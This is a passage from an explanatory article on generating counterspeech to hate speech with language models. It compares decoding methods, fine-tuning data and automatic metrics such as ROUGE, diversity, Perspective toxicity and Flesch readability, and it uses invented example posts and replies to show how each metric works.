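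The comparison favoured the two winners, GPT-2 and DialoGPT, in some ways. GPT-2 had drafted most of the dataset, so the human-edited replies were partly in its own style. Tekiroğlu and colleagues respond that DialoGPT also did well, although its original training text was different, but DialoGPT is an extension of GPT-2, so its result only partly addresses the concern. Both models also had 355 million weights, against 139 to 247 million for the others, so some of their lead may be due to size.

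The decoding results are easier to interpret because the method can change while the model stays the same. These figures are for GPT-2. Overlap with the human reply is scored from 0 to 1. Annotators rated about 50 replies per method for suitability and specificity, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Decoding method | Overlap | Repetition rate | Toxicity | Suitability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
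| Beam search | 0.220 | 23.1 | 0.354 | 4.31 | 2.50 |
| Top-k | 0.196 | 4.8 | 0.342 | 3.04 | 3.15 |
| Top-p | 0.201 | 6.2 | 0.366 | 3.44 | 3.06 |
| Top-k and top-p | 0.206 | 6.6 | 0.312 | 3.49 | 2.80 |

Beam search produced the most suitable replies but also by far the most repetitive ones. Top-k replies were varied and specific but suited the post less well. The annotators would have used 88% of the beam search replies as a starting point, compared with 73% of the top-k replies. Tekiroğlu and colleagues still chose top-k for their next experiment because they valued new and specific arguments most. An organisation that answers a handful of posts a day might reasonably choose beam search, because few readers would see more than one of its replies.

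Across all five models, beam search produced replies with the highest average toxicity, at 0.40, compared with 0.35 to 0.38 for the other decoding methods. Much of that gap comes from BART, and for GPT-2, beam search fell in the middle of the range. The toxicity of these replies seems to have depended more on the model than on the decoding method.

### Groups missing from the training data

New targets of hatred keep appearing, so Tekiroğlu and colleagues also tested GPT-2 on groups that were absent from its fine-tuning data. They took 600 pairs for each of five groups (Jews, LGBT+ people, migrants, Muslims and women) and fine-tuned five versions of the model, each without the pairs for one group. Each version then generated replies to the 600 posts about the group left out of its training.

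Overlap with the human replies fell to between 0.160 and 0.176, from 0.196 when the model had trained on every group. The generated replies became slightly more novel, meaning they shared fewer words with the training data. Overlap was highest for women and Muslims. Tekiroğlu and colleagues attribute this to related groups that were still in the training data, namely LGBT+ people for women, since both concern gender, and Jews for Muslims, since both are religious groups. Across the five groups, overlap was higher when the human replies used wording closer to the training data. The correlation between overlap and the human replies' novelty was strong (−0.89 on average) but weakened to −0.42 when they left the most closely related group out of the calculation.

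Five groups are very few for a correlation. These versions of the model also had about 3,100 training pairs instead of 4,003, which could account for part of the fall. Nobody rated the replies in this test, and a lower overlap means only that they were less like the human ones, not necessarily that they were worse. Still, a team that expects attacks on a new group would do well to include training pairs about a similar one.

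### Current practice

Researchers have since moved to larger models with broader training, which they usually adapt with LoRA. They still choose models that fit on one or two graphics cards, so most are far smaller than the commercial chatbots of 2026.

| Work | Model | Training settings | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russo | Llama-eus-8B | LoRA, rank 16, α 16, learning rate 0.00005, 3 epochs | 396 in each of four languages |
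| Farhan and Kaushik | Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B | QLoRA, rank 16, α 16, 300 to 3,000 steps | 396 per language, trained separately |
| Muhammad and colleagues | Six models with 135 million to 3 billion weights | LoRA, learning rate 0.0002, 1 epoch | 9,378 |

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. Training at a high rate for one epoch or a low rate for three can teach the model the style of the replies without making it memorise them.

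The system in the first row was an entry in the 2025 shared task. Russo (2025), in *TrenTeam at Multilingual Counterspeech Generation*, started from Llama-eus-8B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B adapted to Basque. Without further training, the model's replies were too long and strayed off topic. Each hateful post in the shared-task data comes with five background sentences. Russo fine-tuned a second model to rank these sentences, used it to pick the two most useful, and trained Llama-eus-8B to write a reply using only those two.

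Russo's model had learned to imitate its training pairs. In English, its replies had the highest overlap with the human ones of any entry, at 53.9 out of 100. A model judge (a language model that rates replies in place of people) gave them about the same total score as the human replies, 1,146 against 1,176. The highest-scoring entry received 2,523 from the judge, but its overlap was only 19.0 and its replies were more than twice as long.

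The model copied background sentences almost word for word, imitating the human replies in the training data, which often include long stretches of them. When a post said that women should stay at home and raise children, the model replied that working women would mostly prefer part-time jobs if they had the choice. This reply is on topic and comes straight from the supplied material, but it partly concedes the post's point.

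Teams that choose decoding settings by experiment have to decide what to optimise. Muhammad and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 1, then values of k from 20 to 100, then values of p from 0.1 to 0.9, each time on samples of 100 validation posts. They judged the replies on diversity, novelty and similarity to a human reply, and chose a temperature of 1, a k of 60 and a p of 0.9. The first two criteria reward variety, so unsurprisingly temperature and p both came out at the top of their ranges. The criteria did not include toxicity, although early tests had produced toxic replies, particularly from the fine-tuned models.

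Sampling also means a second run would give different replies. Cima and colleagues generated only one reply to each of 128 toxic comments with each configuration, which they list as a limitation. Generating several replies per comment would show how much of the difference between two configurations comes from random sampling.

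## Score the replies

After a configuration has generated replies to every test post, a team scores the replies automatically. Relevance, diversity and readability are calculated with formulas simple enough to work out by hand, while toxicity is scored by another trained model. A bad reply can do well on any of the four scores, as the invented post about lazy immigrants illustrates.

### Word overlap with the post

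Cima and colleagues define relevance as the ROUGE score between a reply and the post it answers. ROUGE is a family of scores for the overlap between two texts. The simplest one, ROUGE-1, counts the single words they share:

ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the reply + words in the post)

This is the F1 version, which balances precision (the share of the reply's words that occur in the post) and recall (the share of the post's words that occur in the reply). The post has 14 words and the factual reply has 18. They share three words, "immigrants", "they" and "of", so the score is (2 × 3) / (14 + 18), or 0.19.

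| Text | Words shared with the post | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual reply | immigrants, they, of | 0.19 |
| Empathetic reply | the, of, us | 0.17 |
| Denouncing reply | here | 0.07 |
| Copy of the post | all 14 | 1.00 |

The denouncing reply ranks last, which is fair because it is the least specific. But the empathetic reply's whole score comes from "the", "of" and "us". Its "immigrant" doesn't count as a match because the post has "immigrants", although some programs strip such endings before comparing.

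The score doesn't depend on which side a reply takes. A copy of the post gets a perfect score, and "I agree that immigrants are lazy, and they should not come here" gets 0.46, more than twice the factual reply's score.

To catch the crudest copies, Cima and colleagues separately label a reply as degenerate if it has fewer than ten tokens, breaks off, or repeats at least eight consecutive words of the post. The reply that agrees with the post would pass this check because the longest run it copies is three words, "immigrants are lazy".

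Other ROUGE variants count shared two-word sequences (ROUGE-2) or measure the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with or without gaps (ROUGE-L). The factual reply's score drops from 0.19 to 0.13 with ROUGE-L, because "they" comes before "of" in the post but after it in the reply. Cima and colleagues don't name a variant in their definition of relevance, so another team can't be sure of calculating it the same way.

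They tested whether the choice of measure mattered by recalculating all their ROUGE-based scores with BLEU, an overlap measure from machine translation, and with BERTScore, which compares meanings. For diversity, the three measures largely agreed. For relevance, ROUGE and BLEU agreed, but BERTScore barely correlated with either. A configuration whose replies share many words with the posts therefore doesn't necessarily produce replies that are close to them in meaning.

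### Similarity to a human reply

Many researchers compare the generated reply with the human reply in the dataset, called the reference reply, rather than with the post. This only measures how closely the model matched what one person wrote.

If the factual reply is the reference, the empathetic reply has a ROUGE-1 score of 0.20 and the denouncing reply 0.13, although all three are reasonable answers to the post. A reply that simply copied the hateful post would score 0.19, about the same as the empathetic reply and higher than the denouncing one. That copy would get the highest score if replies were compared with the post instead.

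A reply is most likely to score well against a reference when it reuses the reference's wording, even if it means the opposite. For example, "Most immigrants of working age have no job, and they pay no tax on their wages like everyone else" scores 0.92.

BERTScore is an attempt to give credit for different words with similar meanings. The language model BERT turns each token of both texts into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. For every token in the generated reply, the program finds the most similar token in the reference. The average of these similarities is the precision. The program then does the same in the other direction to get the recall, and combines the two:

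BERTScore = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This method can match "job" in the reference to "work" in the reply. But it can also score a false statement and its correction as near matches, because they use mostly the same words in similar contexts.

BLEURT replaces the formula with a trained model. Its developers at Google trained a version of BERT on people's ratings of machine translations, so that it predicts a rating from a text and its reference. The scores have no fixed scale. In *On Zero-Shot Counterspeech Generation by LLMs*, Saha, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) report only negative averages and explain that this is normal because BLEURT isn't calibrated. Muhammad and colleagues report averages that are all around 0.3, but this doesn't mean their replies are better, because BLEURT scores are comparable only within one experiment, with the same version of BLEURT and the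 same references.

Muhammad and colleagues also found that average BERTScores varied little across their six models, from 0.51 to 0.54. They did not expect high values from either measure, since a good reply need not paraphrase the reference and often benefits from different wording. A dataset with several human replies to each post makes the comparison fairer, because the program can keep the best match.

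### Diversity

Cima and colleagues measure diversity by comparing every reply from a configuration with every other. For n replies:

Diversity = 1 − [1 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ ROUGE(reply i, reply j)

The sum runs over all pairs where i and j differ, so the formula is 1 minus the average similarity. A set of 128 replies has 8,128 different pairs.

Of the three example replies, the factual and empathetic ones share "of", "a", "and" and "on", which gives a ROUGE-1 score of 0.20. The factual and denouncing replies share "and" and "like" (0.13), and the empathetic and denouncing replies share only "and" (0.06). The average over the three pairs is 0.13, so the diversity is 1 − 0.13 = 0.87. If all three replies were identical, the diversity would be 0.

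An average over pairs can hide a lot of repetition. If a program answers 130 posts with ten canned replies that share no words, using each 13 times, a user who follows it will keep seeing the same sentences. But two of its answers picked at random will be identical only 9% of the time, so its diversity is 0.91, higher than that of the three example replies.

This kind of repetition lowers Distinct-n, the measure of varied wording in the ParsCN comparison. Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number of n-word sequences.

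The three example replies contain 54 words, of which 47 are different, so distinct-1 is 0.87. No two-word sequence occurs twice, so distinct-2 is 1. The program with ten canned replies would score below 0.08 on both, because at least 12 of every 13 words and two-word sequences would be repeats.

For CrowdCounter, Saha and colleagues also calculated bigram entropy, which rises when a text has many different two-word sequences and uses them about equally often. Their main diversity score, on which CrowdCounter did better than the Gab and Reddit data, compares the replies' meanings. A language model converts each reply into a list of numbers, and the score is 1 minus the average similarity between these lists. Replies that make the same point, such as "Immigrants pay tax" and "Newcomers contribute to the budget", can therefore count as similar even when they have no words in common.

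Novelty compares the generated replies with the training replies instead of with each other. A common version, from Wang and Wan (2018), takes the number of distinct words that a generated reply shares with a training reply and divides it by the number of distinct words in the two together. It repeats this for every training reply and subtracts the highest result from 1. If the training set contained only the empathetic reply, a generated copy of the factual reply would have a novelty of 0.89, because the two replies share 4 of their 35 distinct words. A reply that the model had memorised word for word would get 0, so novelty is a useful check for overfitting.

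None of these measures requires a reply to make sense. Three strings of random words with no overlap would have a diversity of 1, higher than that of the three example replies. Saha and colleagues gave models hateful posts without training them on counterspeech. On posts from Multi-target CONAN, DialoGPT had a diversity of more than 0.8, compared with 0.66 for ChatGPT. But when a post said that Muslims were taking over, DialoGPT answered with a remark about getting a reference and "The irony is lost at the end of that sentence". A classifier trained to recognise counterspeech gave ChatGPT's replies an average score of 0.95 and DialoGPT's about 0.15.

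Muhammad and colleagues saw the same thing with small models. The two smallest, with 135 million and 360 million weights, had the highest diversity of the six, at 0.77 and 0.75. Human raters called about 13% of the sampled replies from each of these two models gibberish, compared with about 1% or less for the other four. The sample covered only replies to prompts with one example, while the diversity figures are averages over several methods, but the gap is too wide for this difference to explain.

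Safety training can lower the diversity score. One of the Llama models refused to answer 10% of the posts, typically with a line such as "I cannot generate harmful content". Refusals resemble one another, so they reduce diversity even when the remaining replies are varied. It makes sense to count and remove both refusals and gibberish before calculating diversity.

### Toxicity

Toxicity classifiers learn from texts that people have labelled. Given a new text, a classifier with two classes produces one number for "toxic" and one for "non-toxic", and a program converts them into a score between 0 and 1, just as it converts logits into word probabilities at a temperature of 1:

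Toxicity = exp(toxic) / [exp(toxic) + exp(non-toxic)]

If the two numbers are 0 and 2, the toxicity is 1/(1 + 7.39), or 0.12. This means the classifier strongly favours "non-toxic". It doesn't mean that the reply is 12% as rude as the worst possible reply, or that 12% of readers would object.

Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched Perspective, the classifier that Cima and colleagues used, in 2017, and it became the standard tool for measuring toxicity. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study it and concluded that it was never fit for that role. They describe several problems:

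- Jigsaw adjusted the scores to an artificial collection in which half the texts were toxic, so they don't correspond to how common or how severe toxicity is in a real one.
- By Jigsaw's definition, a toxic comment is both rude and likely to drive people away, but the people who labelled the training texts could mark a comment as toxic if it met only one of these conditions.
- The classifier judges a text in isolation, without the post it answers or any information about the author.
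- Jigsaw retrained it without version numbers. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%.
- An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

Muhammad and colleagues used the open-source classifier Detoxify, and Saha and colleagues used a BERT model trained on HateXplain, a dataset of posts from Gab and Twitter. Each classifier has its own training data and definition of toxicity, so an average score of 0.1 from one isn't comparable with 0.1 from another.

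### Average toxicity and the share of toxic replies

A team can summarise the toxicity of a configuration's replies as an average or as the share above a threshold, usually 0.5. These measures can rank configurations differently. Suppose one configuration produces ten replies that all score 0.2, and another produces nine that score 0.1 and one that scores 0.9. The second has the lower average (0.18 against 0.20), but one of its ten replies is toxic. A charity that posts replies under its own name would probably prefer the first.

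This reversal occurs in the results of Cima and colleagues. When they trained the model on the Reddit intervention data and gave it the author's earlier comments, the replies had an average toxicity of 0.172, and 5.5% scored above 0.5. Another configuration, trained on Multi-target CONAN and ordinary Reddit comments, had a lower average (0.144) but a higher share above 0.5 (8.6%). These shares are only seven and eleven replies out of 128, so their order could easily change in another run. The average is more stable because it uses all 128 scores, but it can hide the few replies that would do the most harm.

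The threshold is arbitrary. Some researchers use 0.7, and Hartmann and colleagues found that many don't report their threshold. Replies can also come close to the threshold even when the share above it is zero. No reply from Cima and colleagues' untuned model reached 0.5, but the most toxic one scored 0.43. Publishing the average, the share and the highest score together takes one extra line in a table.

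### Quoted insults and polite hate

To measure how often classifiers confuse mentioning an insult with using it, Gligorić and colleagues tested several on hateful statements and expert-written counterspeech. Perspective's toxicity score misclassified 20% (± about 7.5 percentage points) of the counterspeech as hateful and missed 37% of the hateful statements. Its insult score misclassified only 4% of the counterspeech but missed 61% of the hateful statements. GPT-4 did better overall, misclassifying 9% of the counterspeech and missing 20% of the hateful statements.

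GPT-4 misclassified 29% of the counterspeech with quotation marks and 7% of the rest, even though quotation marks show that the words are someone else's. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people quote word for word when the language is especially severe. But the sample seems to have included only seven replies with quotation marks, since the published error rates for them are all multiples of one-seventh.

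GPT-3.5's error rate also varied with the group under attack. It misclassified 14% of the counterspeech about Jews but only 0.4% of that about migrants. Two configurations whose replies are equally polite can therefore get different toxicity scores because they answered posts about different groups. All configurations in a comparison should answer the same posts.

Instructions can reduce the confusion. Gligorić and colleagues explained the difference between use and mention to GPT-4, gave it examples and asked it to reason step by step. Its error rate on counterspeech fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of hateful statements it recognised fell only from 80% to 78%. This remedy works only with language models, because Perspective can't be given instructions.

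The opposite error is to accept a hateful reply because its language is polite. A low toxicity score is evidence that a reply isn't rude, but not that it is counterspeech. "You make a fair point, and I wish more people would say so" contains no rude words, but as a reply to the invented post it endorses the prejudice. Muhammad and colleagues found that their smallest model's replies had an average toxicity of just 0.11, yet people judged that 37% of the replies they rated supported the hate speech.

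### Classifiers after Perspective

Perspective closes after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Until then, teams that already have access can still use it. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February 2026 and isn't offering direct help with moving to another tool.

After that, nobody will be able to reproduce Perspective's toxicity scores or add a new model to a comparison that used them. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but these don't help with new replies. They recommend human labels where possible, or a classifier with downloadable weights and a clear version number. They found no tool that both keeps its versions fixed and defines exactly what it measures.

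| Classifier | Output | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Scores from 0 to 1 for toxicity, insult, threat and other attributes | Closes on 31 December 2026 |
| Detoxify | Scores from 0 to 1 | Treats swearing as toxic whatever its purpose, covers seven languages against Perspective's 18, and learned from Jigsaw's data |
| BERT model trained on HateXplain | Confidence from 0 to 1 that a text is toxic | Learned from social media posts, not from replies to hate |
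| OpenAI's moderation service | Results for 13 fixed categories | OpenAI can change the model without changing its name |
| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | A judgement based on a policy that the user writes | Results depend on the wording of the policy |

Being able to write a policy helps with counterspeech, because a team could state that quoting an insult to reject it is acceptable. Gligorić and colleagues did much the same in their prompt, although they tested only GPT models. The team should publish its policy with the results.

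Teams that are halfway through a comparison should score all their replies with Perspective before the end of the month, keep the texts, and score them again with a classifier they can download, such as Detoxify. If both classifiers rank the configurations in the same order, the teams can continue with the downloaded one. They have to rescore the old replies either way, because a new configuration scored with Detoxify isn't comparable with a baseline scored with Perspective.

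### Readability

The Flesch Reading Ease score depends on two averages:

Readability = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

A higher score means an easier text. Most English texts score between 0 and 100, but scores outside that range are possible. For example, a text in which every sentence is a single one-syllable word would score 121. Cima and colleagues report readability on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.58 in their results corresponds to a score of 58.

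The factual reply has 18 words, one sentence and 24 syllables, so it scores 75.8. The empathetic reply scores 76.5. The denouncing reply is the easiest to read, at 84.9, partly because it has little to explain.

Two more invented replies show the range. The shorter is "The people you call lazy have jobs and pay taxes like you." It has 12 words in one sentence and 15 syllables:

206.835 − 1.015 × 12 − 84.6 × 1.25 = 88.9

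The longer one imitates a moderator: "I understand that money is tight and that you feel frustrated. But calling immigrants lazy is hurtful and unfair to people who work hard. All members of this community deserve dignity and respect, regardless of nationality. Please share your concerns about employment and public services in a way that invites others to join a constructive discussion." It has 56 words in four sentences and 95 syllables:

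206.835 − 1.015 × 14 − 84.6 × 1.696 = 49.1

Nearly all of the 40-point difference comes from longer words, and only two points come from longer sentences. A model that writes "community", "nationality" and "constructive" in every reply will get a low readability score even if its sentences are short.

A single word can greatly change a short reply's score. Replacing "people" with "immigrants" in the 12-word reply adds one syllable and lowers the score from 88.9 to 81.9, although the reply becomes more specific and no harder to understand. In the 56-word reply, an extra syllable lowers the score by only 1.5 points. Programs also count syllables differently, and counting two syllables instead of three in "families" would raise the empathetic reply's score by almost four points.

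The formula has no term for clarity. Shuffling the words of the factual reply would make it unreadable, but it would still score 75.8. The reply "You are dumb. Go away." scores 102.8, higher than any of the proper replies. In the experiment by Saha and colleagues, DialoGPT's often incoherent replies to the posts from Multi-target CONAN averaged between 65 and 72, while ChatGPT's averaged 30.

Punctuation also affects the score. Many people leave out full stops on social media, and a program then treats the whole reply as one sentence. Without the full stop in the middle, the denouncing reply's score falls from 84.9 to 77.8.

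Saha and colleagues used two other formulas for CrowdCounter. Flesch–Kincaid uses the same two averages as Flesch Reading Ease but gives an American school grade, so a lower number means an easier text. Dale–Chall replaces the syllable count with the share of words not on a list of familiar ones. Its score would therefore depend on whether readers are likely to know "dignity" and "gravity", which is closer to what a team wants to know, but word order doesn't affect it either.

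### How length and wording link the scores

Reply length affects several scores at once, even if the replies are otherwise equal in quality. The invented replies of 12 and 56 words are useful to compare because Cima and colleagues found average lengths of 12 tokens for one fine-tuned configuration and 56 for the untuned model.

| | 12-word reply | 56-word reply |
|---|---|---|
| Words shared with the post | 2 | 4 |
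| ROUGE-1 precision | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Different words / all words | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 88.9 | 49.1 |

The long reply is twice as relevant as the short one by recall, but less relevant by precision or F1. Longer replies also have a lower maximum possible F1. Even if the 56-word reply contained every word of the post, it could only reach 0.40, while the 12-word reply could reach 0.92. A comparison between a model that writes short replies and one that writes long ones may therefore depend on which version of ROUGE the team chose.

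Longer replies also tend to look less diverse because all writers reuse words such as "the" and "and". *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) examines this effect in news articles and summaries. One of its measures adds up the distinct-n scores for sequences of one to four words, so the maximum is 4. Whole articles, which averaged 452 words, scored 2.64, while human summaries of about 52 words scored 3.16. The lower score for articles doesn't mean that journalists write repetitively. Scores based on distinct words correlated strongly with length, while scores based on comparing pairs of texts correlated moderately.

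One way to deal with this is to cut all replies to the length of the shortest before measuring their diversity. But if a new model writes even shorter replies, the team has to rescore everything. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* recommends reporting the length with every diversity score and adding a compression ratio, the total size of the replies divided by their size as a single compressed file. Repetitive text compresses well, so a high ratio indicates low diversity. The ratio is quick to calculate, but length affects it too.

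Readability does not depend directly on total length. Writing the factual reply twice would leave its score at 75.8. Longer replies score lower only when they also have longer sentences or words, as moderators' replies often do.

Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, roughly 80 words of English, so a reply's length can affect its toxicity score. An insult at the end of a 100-word reply doesn't count, so cutting the reply to its second half could raise its score.

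A reply's wording can also affect several scores at once. Repeating the post's words raises the ROUGE score but can also raise the toxicity score, and naming the targeted group can lower the readability score.

These links make it risky to judge a model by one or two scores. A program that only repeated each post would get a perfect ROUGE score for relevance, and its replies would be as diverse as the posts. On the invented post, it would score 91.0 for readability, better than the factual, empathetic or denouncing reply. Of the four scores, only toxicity would be likely to reveal the problem.

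Adding related scores together counts the same quality more than once. Muhammad and colleagues put diversity, novelty, low toxicity, BERTScore and BLEURT on a common scale and added them up, and prompts with one example reply ranked first. When the researchers left out BERTScore and BLEURT, the two scores that depend on a reference reply, prompts without examples ranked first.

Cima and colleagues ranked the 36 configurations on each of seven measures, then looked for the overall ranking with the smallest total difference in position from those seven. Combining rankings avoids adding up scores on different scales. But four of the seven measures are based on ROUGE, so any fault in ROUGE affects four of the rankings being combined.

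## Compare the scores before and after fine-tuning

Cima and colleagues tested 36 configurations on the same toxic comments, so the scores are directly comparable. Fine-tuning generally made the replies more varied and easier to read, but also more toxic. Whether it made them more relevant depended on the training data. *Contextualized Counterspeech*, a 2025 conference paper, reported the experiment. The extended version of July 2026 keeps the scores and adds a regression analysis, two alternative measures of text similarity and a second language model.

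### Six models and six prompts

The experiment starts from LLaMA2-13B, an older Meta model with 13 billion weights, in a version that follows instructions. The researchers fine-tuned it on five selections of data: Multi-target CONAN, the Reddit intervention data, both of these together, Multi-target CONAN with ordinary Reddit conversations, and all three. With the untuned model, that makes six models. Each one answered the comments with six different prompts, which contained:

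- only the toxic comment
- the comment and up to two earlier messages from the thread
- the comment and ten other posts by its author
- the comment and a summary of the author's style and interests, which a model wrote from twenty posts
- the comment, the earlier messages and the ten posts
- the comment, the earlier messages and the summary

Combining six models with six prompts gives 36 configurations. Each configuration replied to the same number of comments, 128, for a total of 4,608 replies. Cima and colleagues describe each configuration by seven factors: the untuned model, the three training corpora and the three kinds of context. No model was trained on the Reddit conversations without Multi-target CONAN, so the experiment can't show the effect of training on those conversations alone.

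The comments come from five Reddit forums about US politics. The researchers found 292 with a Perspective score of at least 0.5 and at least two earlier messages in the thread. They then dropped authors with fewer than 20 comments on Reddit, because the personalised prompts need that many. This left 128 comments, 85 of which come from only eight threads in r/politics.

A comment could qualify by being rude, even if it didn't attack a group. Most of the 128 comments are obscene or insulting, and one reads "Ahh ya sorry! Forgot about that idiot haha." But the prompt tells the model that it is answering hate speech. The scores therefore measure replies to bad-tempered political argument more than replies to the kind of post in Multi-target CONAN.

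The fine-tuned models may also not have started from the untuned model they are compared with. Both papers identify the untuned model as Daniel Furman's *Llama-2-13B-Instruct-v0.2*, which Furman trained on three general collections of instructions. But Cima, Miaschi and colleagues write in their description of one fine-tuned model, *LLaMA-2-13b-chat_CounterSpeech_Mu*, that it was built on LLaMA-2-13b-chat, a different version. All five models released with *Contextualized Counterspeech* have "13b-chat" in their names. If the names are right, part of the gap between the untuned model and the others comes from the starting point and not from the counterspeech data. Comparisons among the five fine-tuned models don't have this problem.

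### What changed

These are the scores for five of the configurations. The first four had only the toxic comment in the prompt. Lower is better for toxicity, and higher is better for the rest.

| Configuration | Relevance | Diversity | Readability | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.117 | 0.562 | 0.576 | 0.050 |
| Multi-target CONAN | 0.129 | 0.754 | 0.805 | 0.119 |
| Multi-target CONAN and Reddit conversations | 0.181 | 0.794 | 0.906 | 0.176 |
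| Reddit intervention data | 0.083 | 0.545 | 0.753 | 0.142 |
| Untuned, with earlier messages in the prompt | 0.120 | 0.566 | 0.574 | 0.040 |

Training on Multi-target CONAN raised diversity by a third and readability by 23 points on the Flesch scale, but more than doubled average toxicity. Adding Reddit conversations further raised diversity, readability and especially relevance, but brought toxicity to three and a half times the untuned model's level.

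Fine-tuning on the intervention data made the replies easier to read but worsened every other score. Relevance fell by 29%, as one might expect from a corpus of short, general requests to behave. The rise in toxicity is harder to explain, because this corpus has the smallest share of toxic texts of the three. Measuring the toxicity of the training data is therefore not enough to predict how toxic a model's replies will be.

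Combining two corpora can make a model more toxic than training it on either one alone. The model trained on both Multi-target CONAN and the intervention data had a toxicity of 0.285, at least twice that of the models trained on just one of them. Adding Reddit conversations raised it to 0.315, the highest of all 36 configurations.

Some of the gains come from shorter replies, which tend to look more diverse and can score higher on ROUGE. Replies averaged 56 tokens from the untuned model and 19 from the model trained on Multi-target CONAN and Reddit conversations.

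The first four rows also show each model with only one of its six prompts. Averaging over all six gives a steadier picture:

| Model | Relevance | Diversity | Readability | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Multi-target CONAN | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| Intervention data | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Multi-target CONAN and intervention data | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
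| Multi-target CONAN and Reddit conversations | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| All three | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.18 |

The small gain in relevance from training on Multi-target CONAN disappears when the prompt includes the author's other posts. With that prompt, the untuned model scored 0.139 and the trained model 0.121. The gain existed only because the untuned model does poorly without context. The gain from adding Reddit conversations is more reliable because it appears with every prompt, but it disappears when the training data also includes the interventions.

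### Separate the effects of the corpora

For each factor, *Contextualized Counterspeech* compared the average scores of configurations with and without it. In this first comparison, Multi-target CONAN and the Reddit conversations each improve relevance, diversity and readability but increase toxicity. The intervention data reduces relevance and diversity and increases toxicity.

This method is easy to follow, but it can make one factor's effect look like another's. For example, average readability is 0.85 for the 24 configurations with Multi-target CONAN and 0.72 for the 12 without it. But six of those 12 use the untuned model, whose replies are much harder to read. The other six, which were trained only on the intervention data, also average 0.85. The improvement seems to come from fine-tuning on any of these corpora, and it looks like an effect of Multi-target CONAN because most of the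 fine-tuned models were trained on that corpus.

The same thing happens with toxicity, which averages 0.154 with Multi-target CONAN and 0.122 without it. Leaving out the untuned configurations raises the second average to 0.174, so Multi-target CONAN then appears to make replies less toxic.

The 2026 version uses regression to estimate the contribution of each factor while allowing for the others. Ordinary linear regression doesn't suit scores between 0 and 1. As Cribari-Neto and Zeileis explain in *Beta Regression in R*, such scores tend to vary less near the two limits and to be lopsided. Beta regression assumes a distribution that can take these shapes, and it models the average score μ like this:

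log(μ / (1 − μ)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is 1 if a configuration has a certain factor and 0 if it doesn't. The program estimates the coefficients b from the data. μ stays between 0 and 1 however large the sum on the right becomes. Cima and colleagues fitted one such model for each score, with the seven factors and 15 pairs of factors. The pairs, called interactions, let one factor change the effect of another.

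These are the coefficients for five of the factors. An asterisk marks those that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Factor | Relevance | Diversity | Readability | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | +0.097 | −0.230 | −1.433* | −0.825* |
| Multi-target CONAN | +0.156* | +0.533* | −0.277* | +0.015 |
| Reddit conversations | +0.502* | +0.570* | +0.758* | +0.569* |
| Intervention data | −0.329* | −0.160 | −0.598* | +1.030* |
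| Earlier messages in the prompt | +0.150* | +0.579* | −0.035 | −0.386* |

For toxicity, b₀ is −1.996. The model trained on Multi-target CONAN therefore gets −1.996 + 0.015 = −1.981, which corresponds to a predicted toxicity of 0.12. Adding Reddit conversations raises the sum by 0.569 to −1.412, or a predicted toxicity of 0.20. The observed averages were 0.119 and 0.176.

Multi-target CONAN has no significant effect of its own on toxicity, while the other two corpora do. However, a model fine-tuned on it still has twice the predicted toxicity of the untuned model, which has its own coefficient of −0.825 and a predicted toxicity of 0.06. The coefficient of +0.015 for Multi-target CONAN measures the effect of adding it to the training data of a model that is being fine-tuned anyway.

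This estimate depends mainly on the configurations with intervention data, because they are the only fine-tuned ones that come both with and without Multi-target CONAN. Their toxicity, averaged over the six prompts, is 0.171 with Multi-target CONAN and 0.174 without it, which is consistent with a coefficient close to zero. But when the prompt contained only the toxic comment, adding Multi-target CONAN doubled toxicity from 0.142 to 0.285. The regression predicts 0.28 for both, so its large coefficient for the intervention data overstates the toxicity of the model trained on that data alone.

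The first interpretation of the readability scores also needs correcting. Multi-target CONAN slightly lowers readability among fine-tuned models, and the large negative coefficient is for the untuned model.

The effect of the intervention data on toxicity shrinks from +1.030 to about +0.36 when the prompt includes the author's other posts, and to +0.31 when it includes the summary. For the model trained on both Multi-target CONAN and the interventions, toxicity fell from 0.285 to 0.127 with the posts and 0.112 with the summary. The Reddit conversations add little toxicity to a model already trained on the intervention data, since an interaction of −0.472 cancels most of their +0.569 effect. Including earlier messages in the prompt lowers toxicity, but adding the author's other posts as well largely cancels that reduction.

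The analysis involves 154 significance tests, 22 for each of seven scores, so about eight would be significant at the 5% level by chance even if no factor had an effect. The main effects of the Reddit conversations and the intervention data on toxicity are unlikely to be due to chance, with p-values below 0.001. Coefficients that only just pass the 5% threshold deserve less trust.

### Change the measure, then the model

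The diversity results held up when Cima and colleagues replaced ROUGE with BLEU or BERTScore, so fine-tuned models do seem to write more varied replies.

The relevance results held with BLEU but not with BERTScore. Cima and colleagues still conclude that their scores are, on the whole, fairly independent of the measure, which is too strong a claim for relevance. The rise from 0.129 to 0.181 with Reddit conversations shows that the replies reuse more of the post's words or add fewer of their own, but it is not good evidence that they engage more closely with what the post says.

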